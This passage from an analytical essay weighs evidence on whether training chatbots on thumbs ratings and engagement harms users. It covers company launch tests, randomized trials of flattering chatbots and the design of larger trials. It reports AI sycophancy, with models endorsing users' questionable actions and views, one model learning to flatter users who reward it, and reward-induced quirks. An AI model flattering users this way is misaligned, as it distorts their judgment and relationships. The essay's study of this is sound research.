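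Meta's test would have the same weakness if a chat character harmed its users without driving them away. Meta describes the product as centered on entertainment, social connection and well-being, but it reports no downstream outcomes, only engagement, annotators' preferences, standard benchmarks, and features of the replies such as refusals and tone. A 19.4% increase in engagement depth could mean that people enjoyed better conversations, that they put off sleep or time with friends to keep chatting, or both. The tests can't distinguish between these, and a win-rate limit wouldn't help, because such limits protect engagement.

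Large companies could measure at least some rare harms. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations, though signs in a transcript are not a diagnosis. An A/B test with about 34,000 users per group would have an 80% chance, the usual standard, of detecting a doubling of that rate. Detecting a 10% rise would take 2.4 million users per group. A detector's false alarms would increase these numbers, but ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, which would be enough for such tests.

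### The case for listening to users

OpenAI defends user feedback by saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Its spokesperson also told the *New York Times* that people's return visits show ChatGPT is useful. The first claim has good support. In the GPT-4o case, users' public complaints exposed within two days what the company's formal tests had missed.

Something similar happened after OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was too familiar, and the company investigated. Gizmodo reports that a safety researcher had noticed ChatGPT using the word "goblin" unusually often and suggested including this in the review. Use of the word had risen by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward used in training a "Nerdy" personality. It removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and showed the habit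 too.

Feedback can also draw attention to factual errors. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant in difficult conversations that users had flagged for errors. This figure may overstate the general improvement, because if the older model happened to do badly in the flagged conversations, a different model would tend to do better on them even if it were no more accurate overall. OpenAI also reported 52.5% fewer false claims on high-stakes questions in areas such as medicine and law, which suggests that much of the improvement was real.

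In all these cases, someone could see the fault, whether it was gushing praise, a strange word or a wrong fact. A user whose mistaken belief the chatbot confirms sees no fault to report. Companies also learn more from written complaints than from ratings, because complaints explain what went wrong, as the tone team's objections to HH did before launch. It is harder to say how much weight such objections deserve in general. We know about these because they turned out to be right, and OpenAI has not published how often its testers disliked updates that later caused no trouble.

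Training a model on feedback also makes that feedback less useful as a warning, as happens with other surrogate measures. A model that gets fewer thumbs-downs after training may have fewer faults, or its faults may just be harder to notice. Meta keeps its training conversations separate from those it uses for offline evaluation, so a model can't score well by memorizing examples. That separation doesn't help if the people rating both sets overlook the same faults.

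## Randomized experiments with people who use flattering chatbots

OpenAI's and Meta's launch tests measured whether users came back, not how the conversations affected them. Academic researchers have studied those effects by randomly assigning people to chatbots that flatter them to different degrees, then asking them about their conflicts, opinions and friendships. Most of these experiments involve a single conversation, but a few last three or four weeks.

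### One conversation about a personal conflict

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 Americans recall a real conflict, such as leaving a sibling off a party guest list, and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Both versions of the chatbot ran on GPT-4o and were told to stay polite and empathic. One was told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

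People who talked to the approving version rated themselves more in the right, by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also less willing to apologize, make amends or change their own behavior, by 0.49 points (0.22 to 0.75). In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. The effects were larger, at 1.5 to 2.1 points for feeling in the right and 1.0 to 1.3 points for willingness to repair the relationship. When these participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

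The approving chatbot was realistic, in that ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users' actions at similar rates when the researchers gave them the same conversations. Few products, however, tell users that their behavior is morally unacceptable, as the disapproving chatbot did. The experiment had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so it can't show whether approval hardened people's views, disapproval softened them, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval.

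*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment by some of the same researchers, with 1,099 people and a neutral chatbot for comparison. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to a flattering chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and were no less willing to consider the other person's perspective. The two experiments were designed to answer different questions, but the contrast suggests that disapproval may account for a good part of the effect in the earlier one.

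### What "49% more often" means

Cheng and colleagues also report that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. That figure is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. On general advice questions, humans affirmed the user 39% of the time and the models about 87% of the time, which is 48 points higher and more than twice as often.

The other comparison used Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human rate was 0% by construction. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. A relative increase from zero is undefined. Stanford (2026) says the 49% covers both sets of prompts, which roughly fits an average of 48 and 51 percentage points.

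The size of the gap also depends on which answers are included. The researchers excluded answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the user's action. On the advice questions, this removed between 57% and 86% of each model's answers and 68% of the human ones. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the full counts in a preprint of the same paper. With every answer included, the models still explicitly endorsed the user about twice as often as humans did (about 25% versus 12% of the time), but the gap shrinks from 48 percentage points to 13. The human answers came from advice columnists and top-voted Reddit comments, which may be blunter than what a friend would say.

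### Political opinions and paid decisions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Short conversations with flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged their views had the opposite effect. Participants saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased. One-sided facts caused the change in attitudes, while validation increased people's enjoyment. A chatbot could therefore stop validating users and still make their attitudes more extreme by presenting one-sided facts.

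These results concern chatbots at two extremes. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that standard models had no effect on attitudes in the same experiments. In their own experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a pool of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and estimating a tax bill. Most of the decisions affected participants' pay. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide straight away without a chatbot, to talk for a few minutes with a chatbot resembling ChatGPT, or to talk with a more flattering version.

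The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning. The share was 77% for the flattering version. The researchers measured how far apart people with opposite leanings ended up.

| Before deciding | Gap between people with opposite leanings (SD) | Change from no chatbot (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 1.03 | |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.81 | −0.22 (−0.28 to −0.15) |
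| More flattering chatbot | 1.00 | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |

People who talked to the flattering chatbot ended up 0.18 SD further apart than people who talked to the less flattering one, but no further apart than people who talked to nobody. An experiment with only the two chatbots would have missed the second result. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap.

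This is probably because even a flattering chatbot mentions facts and arguments people had overlooked. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. It also made people more confident, and their greater accuracy justified part of that increase. However, Conlon and Schwardmann cite *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) as evidence that using AI may strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information in favor of what one already believes.

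The paid decisions are weaker evidence about personal conflicts. A person dividing $3 with a stranger has little pride at stake, while someone describing a fight with a partner may want to be told they were right. The chatbot is also given the rules of a lottery but only one person's account of a fight, so it has less information to offer about the fight.

A smaller experiment found no effect on how often people changed their minds. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day work week, with one of four versions of a chatbot: the default, two flattering versions, and an "objective" one that put accuracy ahead of agreement. Participants changed their opinion ratings in 36–39% of discussions with each version. But with about 150 discussions per version, the experiment would usually have missed a difference of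 less than roughly 16 percentage points. Participants' confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the default, though the overall test for this outcome was not significant after correction (p = 0.056).

### Three weeks of personal advice

Ibrahim and colleagues ran five preregistered studies, with 3,075 people in total, to test whether flattery from chatbots changes how people feel about their friends and family, which a single conversation can't show. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o. The flattering one had instructions to support the user's views. The neutral one wrote an ordinary answer, and a second step removed any validating language. Some studies also included a challenging chatbot that questioned the user's reasoning.

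The first three studies were short. In the first, 228 people surveyed wanted care and validation much more from someone close to them than from AI (differences of 0.77 and 0.64 SD), but wanted practical information about equally from both. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal problem with a flattering or neutral chatbot. They rated the flattering one higher on care (0.54 SD) and validation (0.73 SD), but not significantly higher on information. In the third, 592 people had such a conversation and then imagined discussing the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the flattering chatbot expected to need more effort to be understood (0.18 SD) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD).

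The fourth study was a three-week trial that randomly assigned 1,364 people to the flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake and uncritical support could do harm. The table compares the flattering chatbot with the neutral one.

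| Outcome | Primary outcome? | Difference (SD) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclination to seek advice from the chatbot relative to close friends and family | Yes | +0.19 | 0.034 |
| Feeling understood by other people | Yes | −0.08 | 0.295 |
| Intellectual humility | Yes | +0.01 | 0.861 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | Yes | +0.06 | 0.263 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | No, exploratory | −0.20 | 0.022 |
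| Time spent with other people | No | −0.03 | 0.719 |

By the end of the experiment, people who used the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends or family. Their average satisfaction with social interactions was 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. A drop of 0.20 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile of satisfaction to the 42nd.

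The satisfaction result is the most important in the trial, but also one of the less secure. The researchers listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, not as a main test. They corrected its p-value for comparisons between groups, but not for the many outcomes they measured. The finding would be more convincing if a second trial made satisfaction its main outcome and found the same result.

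The null results do not rule out effects of similar size. The p-value for feeling understood by other people implies a 95% interval of about −0.23 to 0.07 SD. Assuming groups of about 340 people, the interval for time spent with others would be about −0.18 to 0.12 SD. Any average change over three weeks was probably modest.

The trial had a group without a chatbot, but the paper's main text compares satisfaction only between chatbots. The difference may mean that flattery made people less happy with their friends, which would be a harm, or that three weeks with a neutral adviser made people happier with theirs, which would be a benefit that the flattering chatbot didn't provide.

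Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people judge their friends against the chatbot. In the neutral group, participants felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the flattering group, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction between the groups. But the researchers randomized only the chatbots, not how understood people felt, so something else, such as a bad month with friends, might have affected both the gap and satisfaction.

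In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, which were unlabeled, and chose one to continue with. They chose the flattering one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, rather than that it gave the most useful advice. The other 45% preferred a neutral or challenging chatbot, but a company that trained one model on everyone's choices would push it toward the majority's preference.

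### Trials of ordinary chatbots

Two other trials tested chatbots that the researchers had not told to flatter. In 2025, MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day. The researchers randomly assigned people to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. These differences had no significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. People who used ChatGPT more did worse on these measures, but they had chosen how much to use it, so lonelier people may have talked to it more.

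That trial had no control group without a chatbot, as Guingrich and Graziano (2025) note in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. If ChatGPT made every user equally lonelier, all the groups would have changed by the same amount and the trial would still have found no difference between them. Its null result therefore applies to differences between voices and topics, and doesn't show that using a chatbot is harmless.

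Guingrich and Graziano's own trial did have such a control group. They assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. With about 90 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or larger, before any adjustment for earlier answers. A true effect of 0.20 SD, like the difference in social satisfaction in Ibrahim's trial, would have been significant only about a quarter of the time.

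People who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported that it had more impact on their relationships. The researchers did not randomize this perception, and their measure of impact counted helpful and harmful effects alike, so the correlation isn't evidence of harm. It does suggest that a larger trial should examine users who see the chatbot as humanlike.

### A year of companion use

Trial participants use a chatbot because researchers ask them to. People who choose a companion chatbot and keep using it may react differently, but studying them usually means giving up random assignment. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters and other personas, and reached 439 of them again about a year later.

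About three-quarters of those 439 were still using chatbots. People who had used them more intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and this continued use was associated with lower well-being. The association was small, as 1 SD more intensive use at the start predicted about 0.03 SD lower well-being through continued use. More intensive use at the second survey was also associated with less time spent with other people in person (−0.17 SD).

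Unlike any trial of flattery, the study adds a year of data on people who chose the product themselves. But it can't establish that chatbots displaced friends. The same follow-up survey measured in-person contact and well-being, so either could have influenced the other, and a breakup or a move to a new city could reduce both while increasing chatbot use. Adjusting for well-being a year earlier doesn't account for events in between. Almost two-thirds of the original participants also didn't complete the second survey, and they may have fared differently from those who did.

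### How far the evidence reaches

The table compares the studies by what they tested, on whom and for how long.

| Study | Comparison | Source of any flattery | Main outcomes | Participants | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproving chatbot | Prompt | Judgments and intentions | Assigned | One conversation |
| Rathje and colleagues | Disagreeable and standard chatbots | Prompt | Political attitudes | Assigned | Short conversations |
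| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chatbot | Ordinary training, or a prompt | Decisions, mostly paid | Assigned | About three minutes per chat |
| Naveed and Fain | Default chatbot | Ordinary training, or a prompt | Opinions and writing | Assigned | Short conversations |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral chatbot | Prompt | Attitudes and reported social time | Assigned | Three weeks |
| MIT and OpenAI | Other versions of ChatGPT | Not varied | Reported loneliness, social time and dependence | Assigned | Four weeks |
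| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | Not varied | Reported social health | Assigned | Three weeks |
| Zhang and colleagues | None (observational) | Not varied | Reported well-being | Habitual users | About a year |

Almost all the outcomes are attitudes or self-reports. The main exceptions are the paid decisions, where the chatbots did not push people apart, and some writing tasks. In Naveed and Fain's second experiment, 198 people revised emails with a chatbot's help, and flattery had no detectable effect on the quality of the final drafts. Nobody checked whether participants in the conflict experiments later apologized, and none of the trials surveyed the friends, partners or relatives on the other side of the conflicts. The imagined apologies are suggestive, but apologizing to an imaginary person is easier than apologizing to a real one.

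The evidence on whether some users are more susceptible is mildly reassuring. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than others did. In Ibrahim's trial, the effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties. But neither study recruited people who already relied on a chatbot for companionship.

Three or four weeks is also a short time for relationships to change. In Ibrahim's trial, participants' greater inclination to turn to the chatbot appeared early and persisted, and they felt increasingly understood by it. Participants' chatbots kept no information between conversations, whereas commercial products increasingly do. That memory might strengthen the effect, but people might also tire of a chatbot that agrees with everything.

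### From a chatbot's behavior to its training signal

All the trials that varied flattery did so by changing the instructions given to a model that had already been trained. Training on thumbs-up ratings changes how a model behaves, and that behavior then changes people's judgments or relationships. The trials measure only how the behavior affects people, so even a perfect trial of flattery would not measure the effect of training on ratings.

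Suppose a flattering chatbot affirms users in 90% of its answers, a neutral one does so in 10%, and satisfaction with social interactions differs by 0.20 SD between their users. If adding thumbs ratings to the training raised the share of affirming answers by 4 percentage points, and effects grew in proportion, the change in satisfaction would be

0.20 × 4/80 = 0.01 SD.

These shares are invented, but they illustrate why a trial of flattery can't directly measure the effect of a training signal. An effect of 0.01 SD would be far too small for any of these trials to detect.

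The effects of training a chatbot on user ratings might not be proportional to the effects of prompting it to flatter. A prompted model is instructed to flatter everyone, while a model trained on ratings could learn to flatter mainly the users who reward flattery, as one model did with simulated users. The average amount of flattery might then barely change while a few people received a great deal. Training on ratings can also change several behaviors at once, such as the length of answers or how often a chatbot says goodbye, and a prompt about flattery doesn't reproduce most of these changes.

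The default models in some of these experiments are closer to what users actually get. Naveed and Fain found that their default model, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with a user's stated view 72–80% of the time on questions where 50% would be neutral. When simulated users repeatedly pressed it toward wrong answers, it ended up correct 60% of the time, compared with 82% for the objective version. Its sycophancy came from ordinary training, but the experiment can't show how much came from user ratings.

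Naveed and Fain's participants were less satisfied with the objective version of the chatbot than with the default, by 0.64 points on a five-point scale, but they rated the flattering versions no higher than the default. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Together with the preference for flattering chatbots over neutral or disapproving ones, these results suggest that ratings would discourage a company from making its model much blunter but might not reward more flattery than models already offer.

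That conclusion is tentative. In OpenAI's test, users preferred the GPT-4o update that the company soon withdrew because it was too flattering. The trials also asked every participant for a rating, while thumbs ratings come from the few users who choose to give them. In Anthropic's data, thumbs ratings were more favorable in conversations that risked distorting users' judgment.

None of the studies described here randomly assigned people to models trained on different signals and then measured the effects on their judgment or relationships. Meta's experiment with heart reactions varied the training signal, but it measured users' reactions to the models, not their relationships or well-being. The academic trials measured those outcomes but varied only prompts or product features.

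## How to measure a chat model's effect on a society

If a company trains one chat model on everyone's ratings and releases it to everyone, no user can serve as an unaffected control. People who never rate an answer still get answers shaped by other people's ratings. People who avoid the chatbot are a poor control group too, because they chose to avoid it and they live among people who use it. Comparing today's users with last year's doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings either, because the model, the news and the users' lives have all changed since. To isolate that effect, someone has to train a second model without the ratings.

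A second model may still not be enough to measure an effect that builds up over many rounds of training. Ratings change the model, the new model appeals to some users more than others, and the users who stay supply the next ratings. An experiment with one update covers only one round of this process.

### A political loop

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) examines a loop in which people choose chat models that suit their politics, each model learns from its own users and moves toward their views, and people notice the difference between models and sort themselves further. The evidence combines human data, synthetic ratings and a simulation.

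The human data cover only the choice of model. In an experiment the researchers reported separately, 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and then chose which one to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The partisan gap was 10.3 percentage points in an initial task and 19.9 points in a later task where accurate answers earned participants money.

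The researchers generated the ratings from polls that show how Democrats and Republicans answer the same questions, rather than collecting them from real users. For each of three model families, they trained one copy of an open model on ratings from a simulated audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and another copy with those proportions reversed. They then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. The copies chose different answers on 12%, 21% and 41% of the questions in the three families, averaged over five training runs each. In all 15 runs, the copy trained on the mostly Democratic audience's ratings gave answers that were, on average, more popular among Democrats.

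The 90/10 split was a deliberate stress test, and gentler training produced differences of only 3–4% in the two families where the researchers tried it. Some of the disagreement is also chance, because training involves random steps. A smaller test, with one run per condition on a very small model, shows roughly how much. When each copy learned only from its own audience, the copies disagreed on 31.9% of questions. Disagreement fell steadily as the researchers replaced more of each copy's ratings with ratings from the general population. When both copies learned only from that population, they still disagreed on 3.8% of questions, which must be chance. Repeating the first condition with a different random seed gave 26.9% instead of 31.9%, so small differences between conditions in this test are unreliable, but the overall drop is far too large to be chance.

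For the complete loop there is only a simulation, with 5,000 users and four models. A simplified version with two models shows what it depends on. Suppose half the users sit at −0.4 on a left–right scale and half at +0.4, while the models start at −z and +z. If α is how strongly users favor the closer model, the average position of the right-hand model's audience is 0.4 × tanh(αz), where tanh is a curve that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Each update moves the model a fraction η of the way toward its audience and a fraction λ back toward the center:

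new z = z + η × [0.4 × tanh(αz) − z] − λz

Törnberg and colleagues' main settings are η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01. If z starts at 0.05 and α is 4, one update moves z to 0.051, a change that hardly any experiment would detect. After 100 updates, z is about 0.20, four times its starting value. If α is 2, z shrinks by 2% in the first update and keeps shrinking. The human data are compatible with values of α from about 1 to 4, depending on how different the models seemed to participants, so the data don't show whether real models would drift apart or back together.

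The link from model differences back to users' choices also remains untested. Törnberg and colleagues suggest letting people choose between the two trained copies without knowing which is which. Their pooling result also implies that, in any experiment on ratings, a company that trained both versions on everyone's ratings would largely erase the difference it wanted to measure.

### Two models that differ only in the ratings

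The basic design is to train two models from the same starting point and on the same data, give thumbs ratings some weight in training only one of them, and randomly assign each user to one of the models. The models' training then differs only in the weight given to the ratings, whereas the trials of flattery didn't change a model's training and the GPT-4o update changed more than one thing at once.

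Meta's test of heart reactions shows that adding one training reward can reduce a model's performance on the others. Han and colleagues report that the helpfulness score fell by about 4% when hearts had a moderate weight and 16% when they had a high weight. If users of such a model fared worse, the cause could be its warmth or its less helpful answers. A company deciding whether to use the signal needs to know the combined effect, but anyone trying to fix the problem would need to measure the two effects separately.

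Training randomness is a less obvious problem. With one model in each group, a lucky or unlucky training run affects everyone in the group equally, and adding users doesn't average it out. Suppose that models trained in the same way differ in their effect on some outcome by 0.01 SD from run to run. With K models per group, the smallest effect that the trial could usually detect would be at least

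2.8 × 0.01 × √(2/K),

or 0.04 SD with one model per group and 0.02 SD with four. That would cost more, though perhaps not prohibitively. One round of reinforcement learning for Meta's 70-billion-parameter model took 256 graphics processors one to two days.

This design measures how a user's own model affects that user. It leaves out effects on other people and effects that take longer than the trial to appear.

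### How many people a trial needs

For a survey outcome, the number of people needed per group to detect an effect of d standard deviations 80% of the time is

n = 2 × (2.8 / d)².

For a harm that affects a share p₁ of people in one group and p₂ in the other, it is

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

| Effect to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.10 SD on a survey scale | 1,570 |
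| 0.03 SD on a survey scale | 17,400 |
| Rare harm rises from 1.0 to 2.0 per 10,000 | 235,000 |
| Rare harm rises from 1.0 to 1.2 per 10,000 | 4.3 million |

These figures don't adjust for participants' answers before the trial. Doing so could considerably reduce the survey samples needed. If the ratings do no harm, the sample of 17,400 would also give the trial an 80% chance of producing a 95% interval that excludes a harm of 0.03 SD or more.

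Only a large company could run the trial in the last row, and false alarms would make it harder. If software that scans conversations wrongly flagged one unharmed user in 1,000, false cases would outnumber real ones by about ten to one, and the trial would need more than 40 million people per group.

### Separate ratings for each version

To follow the loop through several rounds, a company has to keep training each model only on ratings from that model's users. This prevents symbiosis bias but leaves each model with less data. Brennan and colleagues warn that the loss can hurt one model more than the other, especially if the groups differ in size. One remedy they describe is to make the two groups the same size and leave everyone else out of the comparison.

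Such groups must be much larger than the survey sample. Meta trained its reward model on 100,000 answers with hearts. Only about one answer in 1,000 gets a heart, so collecting that many takes about 100 million answers. In a group of 17,400 people, each person would have to receive more than 5,700 answers. A company could instead put a million users in each group, collect 100 answers per user, and survey a random sample of the users in each group.

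The model trained without thumbs ratings needs its own conversation data, because developers also use recent conversations as training prompts. If those conversations came from users of the model trained with ratings, that model's behavior could influence the comparison model through the topics people raised and how they phrased their questions.

### Holdouts that last a year or more

Keeping some users on an old version for a year would reveal effects that a short test misses, but chat models improve so quickly that the old version would also be less capable. A better test would give those users a model with every improvement except training on ratings, so that the two groups' models differ only in that training. The company would have to train each release twice.

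But people drop out of long studies. Zhang and colleagues reached only 37% of their Character.AI users again after about a year. At that rate, a trial would need to recruit about 47,000 people per group to end up with 17,400. Dropout also causes bias if one model drives away dissatisfied users while the other keeps them. Researchers should therefore survey people who have stopped using the chatbot, because a company's engagement data no longer cover them. Zhang and colleagues adjusted statistically for who returned, but such adjustments depend on assumptions about the people who didn't return.

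A holdout measures only the added effect of the ratings, so it would miss any change that occurs equally in both groups. In *Tailored to you* (2026), which followed people over repeated conversations with chat models, participants felt closer to the model and told it more about themselves as the sessions went on. Several of the changes were similar in all the experimental groups. As in the four-week ChatGPT trial, only a comparison with a group without a chatbot could show whether using one causes such changes.

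Even a ten-year holdout would miss an effect that reached both groups equally.

### Rolling out a model region by region

To measure effects on people other than the user, a company could randomize whole regions. Users in some regions would get the model trained on ratings, and users elsewhere would get an otherwise identical model not trained on ratings. Researchers would then survey residents, whether or not they had used either model. This would capture effects on users' landlords, partners and coworkers who live in the same region.

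With 50 regions of 10,000 people, and 0.1% of the variation in an outcome lying between regions, the variance of the estimate is larger than under individual randomization by a factor of

1 + 9,999 × 0.001 ≈ 11.

The 500,000 people therefore provide about as much information as 45,000 people randomized individually. If half the regions get each model, the trial can usually detect an effect of 0.026 SD. Surveying everyone would be wasteful, because 1,000 people per region would still provide as much information as 25,000 randomized individually. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that 0.1% of the variation lies between regions. If the share is 1%, the 500,000 people provide less information than 5,000 randomized individually, and the smallest detectable effect triples to about 0.08 SD.

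Companies often launch products in stages. If they chose the order of regions at random, researchers could compare regions that already had the new model with those still waiting. An election or a recession would affect both groups, so it would not distort the comparison as it would in a before-and-after study. But once the last region has the model, no comparison group remains, so the stages must be far enough apart for slow effects to appear before then.

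Regional trials also need to keep ratings from the two groups of regions separate. Otherwise, the model in the waiting regions will be trained on ratings from users of the new one. Even with separate ratings, the trials miss effects that cross regional borders. If people who dislike the new model move to a competitor, the competitor's next model may change too, as in Törnberg's loop, and no single company's trial could reveal a change across the whole market.

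### Studies without a company's help

Outside researchers can run randomized trials on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to versions of Meta's Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning inclined to express feelings, tell users about itself and show personal interest in them. This change was harder for users to undo than a written instruction. When simulated users asked for a different style, models whose style had been set by a written instruction shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the altered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

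In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth conversation, the advantage was only 4 points. A company that collected ratings only after first conversations would therefore have overestimated how much people would like these versions later. Although the advantage shrank, sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew faster among users of the relationship-seeking versions, and after four weeks they were more inclined to seek AI companionship. The effect on emotional health was 0.00 SD, with a 95% interval of −0.05 to 0.05.

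Moderately relationship-seeking versions were more engaging and created more attachment than the most relationship-seeking version. A trial of thumbs ratings should therefore test several weights for the ratings, because comparing only zero with a very high weight could miss the most harmful setting.

Independent researchers could next train models on users' ratings, which Kirk and colleagues didn't do. The participants in their study rated nearly 38,000 conversations, which might be enough to train a modest reward model. If rating were optional, the data would reproduce some of the self-selection in commercial ratings. An AI company wouldn't control the questions or the results in such a trial. But the trial couldn't reproduce a leading company's model, its scale or the reasons people use it, and people may behave differently when they know they're being studied.

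*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares such trials with two alternatives. Researchers can study donated conversations, which show ordinary use but don't establish what caused a change. They can also simulate users, which exposes nobody to harm. But long simulations tend to become unrealistic, and they can't reveal a risk absent from the data behind the simulated users. Simulations such as Törnberg's can help researchers choose what to test, but not estimate how common a harm is.

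### Which outcomes to fix in advance

Researchers should publish a short list of outcomes before they see any data, to limit chance findings. Four would cover the main concerns: users' considered judgment after a delay, their behavior toward other people, the accuracy of their beliefs, and rare severe harms. Dividing the usual 5% significance threshold by four to account for these tests raises the sample needed to detect an effect of 0.03 standard deviations from 17,400 people per group to about 24,800.

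Researchers can measure people's considered judgment of an answer by showing it to them again a month later and asking whether it served them well. By then, a tenant who followed bad legal advice may have learned from the landlord's response that it was wrong. But waiting doesn't help when people still believe something false, like the Claude users who expressed no regret about conspiracy theories.

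Researchers should test accuracy separately, using questions with checkable answers. Before the trial, they should ask participants which topics they expect to discuss, and base the questions on those. If researchers choose the topics afterward, the two groups may face different questions because the models steered them toward different subjects.

The best source on how users treat another person is often that person, whom the trials of flattery left out. A trial could recruit users together with someone close to them, randomize only the user's model, and ask the other person about arguments, apologies and time together. This would measure one kind of spillover without randomizing whole regions. Where that isn't possible, a choice that requires users to give something up, such as time, is more convincing than a statement of intent. For example, Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra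 time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end, and 44% did.

Severe harms are too rare for surveys to measure. *Harmful effects of digital tech*, from St John's College, Cambridge, describes a proposal to use existing registries, such as those for deaths and domestic violence, to record when AI was involved. These records could reveal patterns worth investigating, although officials may look for AI mainly in cases that already seem suspicious. With participants' consent, researchers could instead run a randomized trial and compare total deaths or hospital admissions between the groups, without having to judge which cases a chatbot caused.

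Researchers also need to decide in advance which users might be most susceptible. Suppose a model lowers well-being by 0.5 SD for 2% of its users and affects nobody else. The average effect is 0.01 SD, which takes 157,000 people per group to detect. If a survey before the trial identifies the susceptible users, about 63 of them per group are enough, and a random sample of about 3,150 people would contain that many. Searching for a susceptible subgroup after the trial is much less reliable. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) warns that comparisons among many subgroups are especially likely to produce false positives.

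Mitchell and colleagues suggest using long-term measures of users' well-being as training rewards. That could improve on thumbs ratings, but a measure used as a reward becomes weaker evidence that the training worked, so at least some of the trial's outcomes should stay out of training.

### Whether such a trial is ethical

Companies already train on approval signals and release the results to everyone, without a control group. If the ordinary product is trained on thumbs ratings, researchers who suspect that this causes harm can give some users a version trained without them. This doesn't increase anyone's exposure, just as the 2020 experiment on like-minded sources only reduced such content. Those users may get a worse model, however, if ratings help it correct its mistakes.

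Testing for rare harms before launch puts fewer people at risk. Suppose that ratings raise the rate of a severe harm from 1.0 to 1.2 per 10,000 people during the trial. Among 4.3 million people using the rated model, about 86 more would be harmed. Releasing the same model to 800 million people, ChatGPT's weekly audience in late 2025, would harm about 16,000 more over the same period. The 86 additional harms still wouldn't be acceptable, so an independent board should watch the results and have the power to stop the trial under rules fixed at the start. The board could detect a large rise in harm much sooner than a 20% rise.

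Kirk and colleagues obtained consent, gave participants a button to report harm and end a conversation, and provided information every week and at the end. For studies that last a year, Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, which participants can reconsider during the study. Trials also need to end carefully, because in Kirk's trial, sadness about the end of the conversations rose most in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

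Consent is harder to obtain from the people around a user than from the user. A partner can agree to join a study of pairs, but researchers can't get consent from everyone in a region. Regional trials would therefore need public notice and outside approval, and should compare only models that the company could responsibly release to everyone.

### Acting before the results arrive

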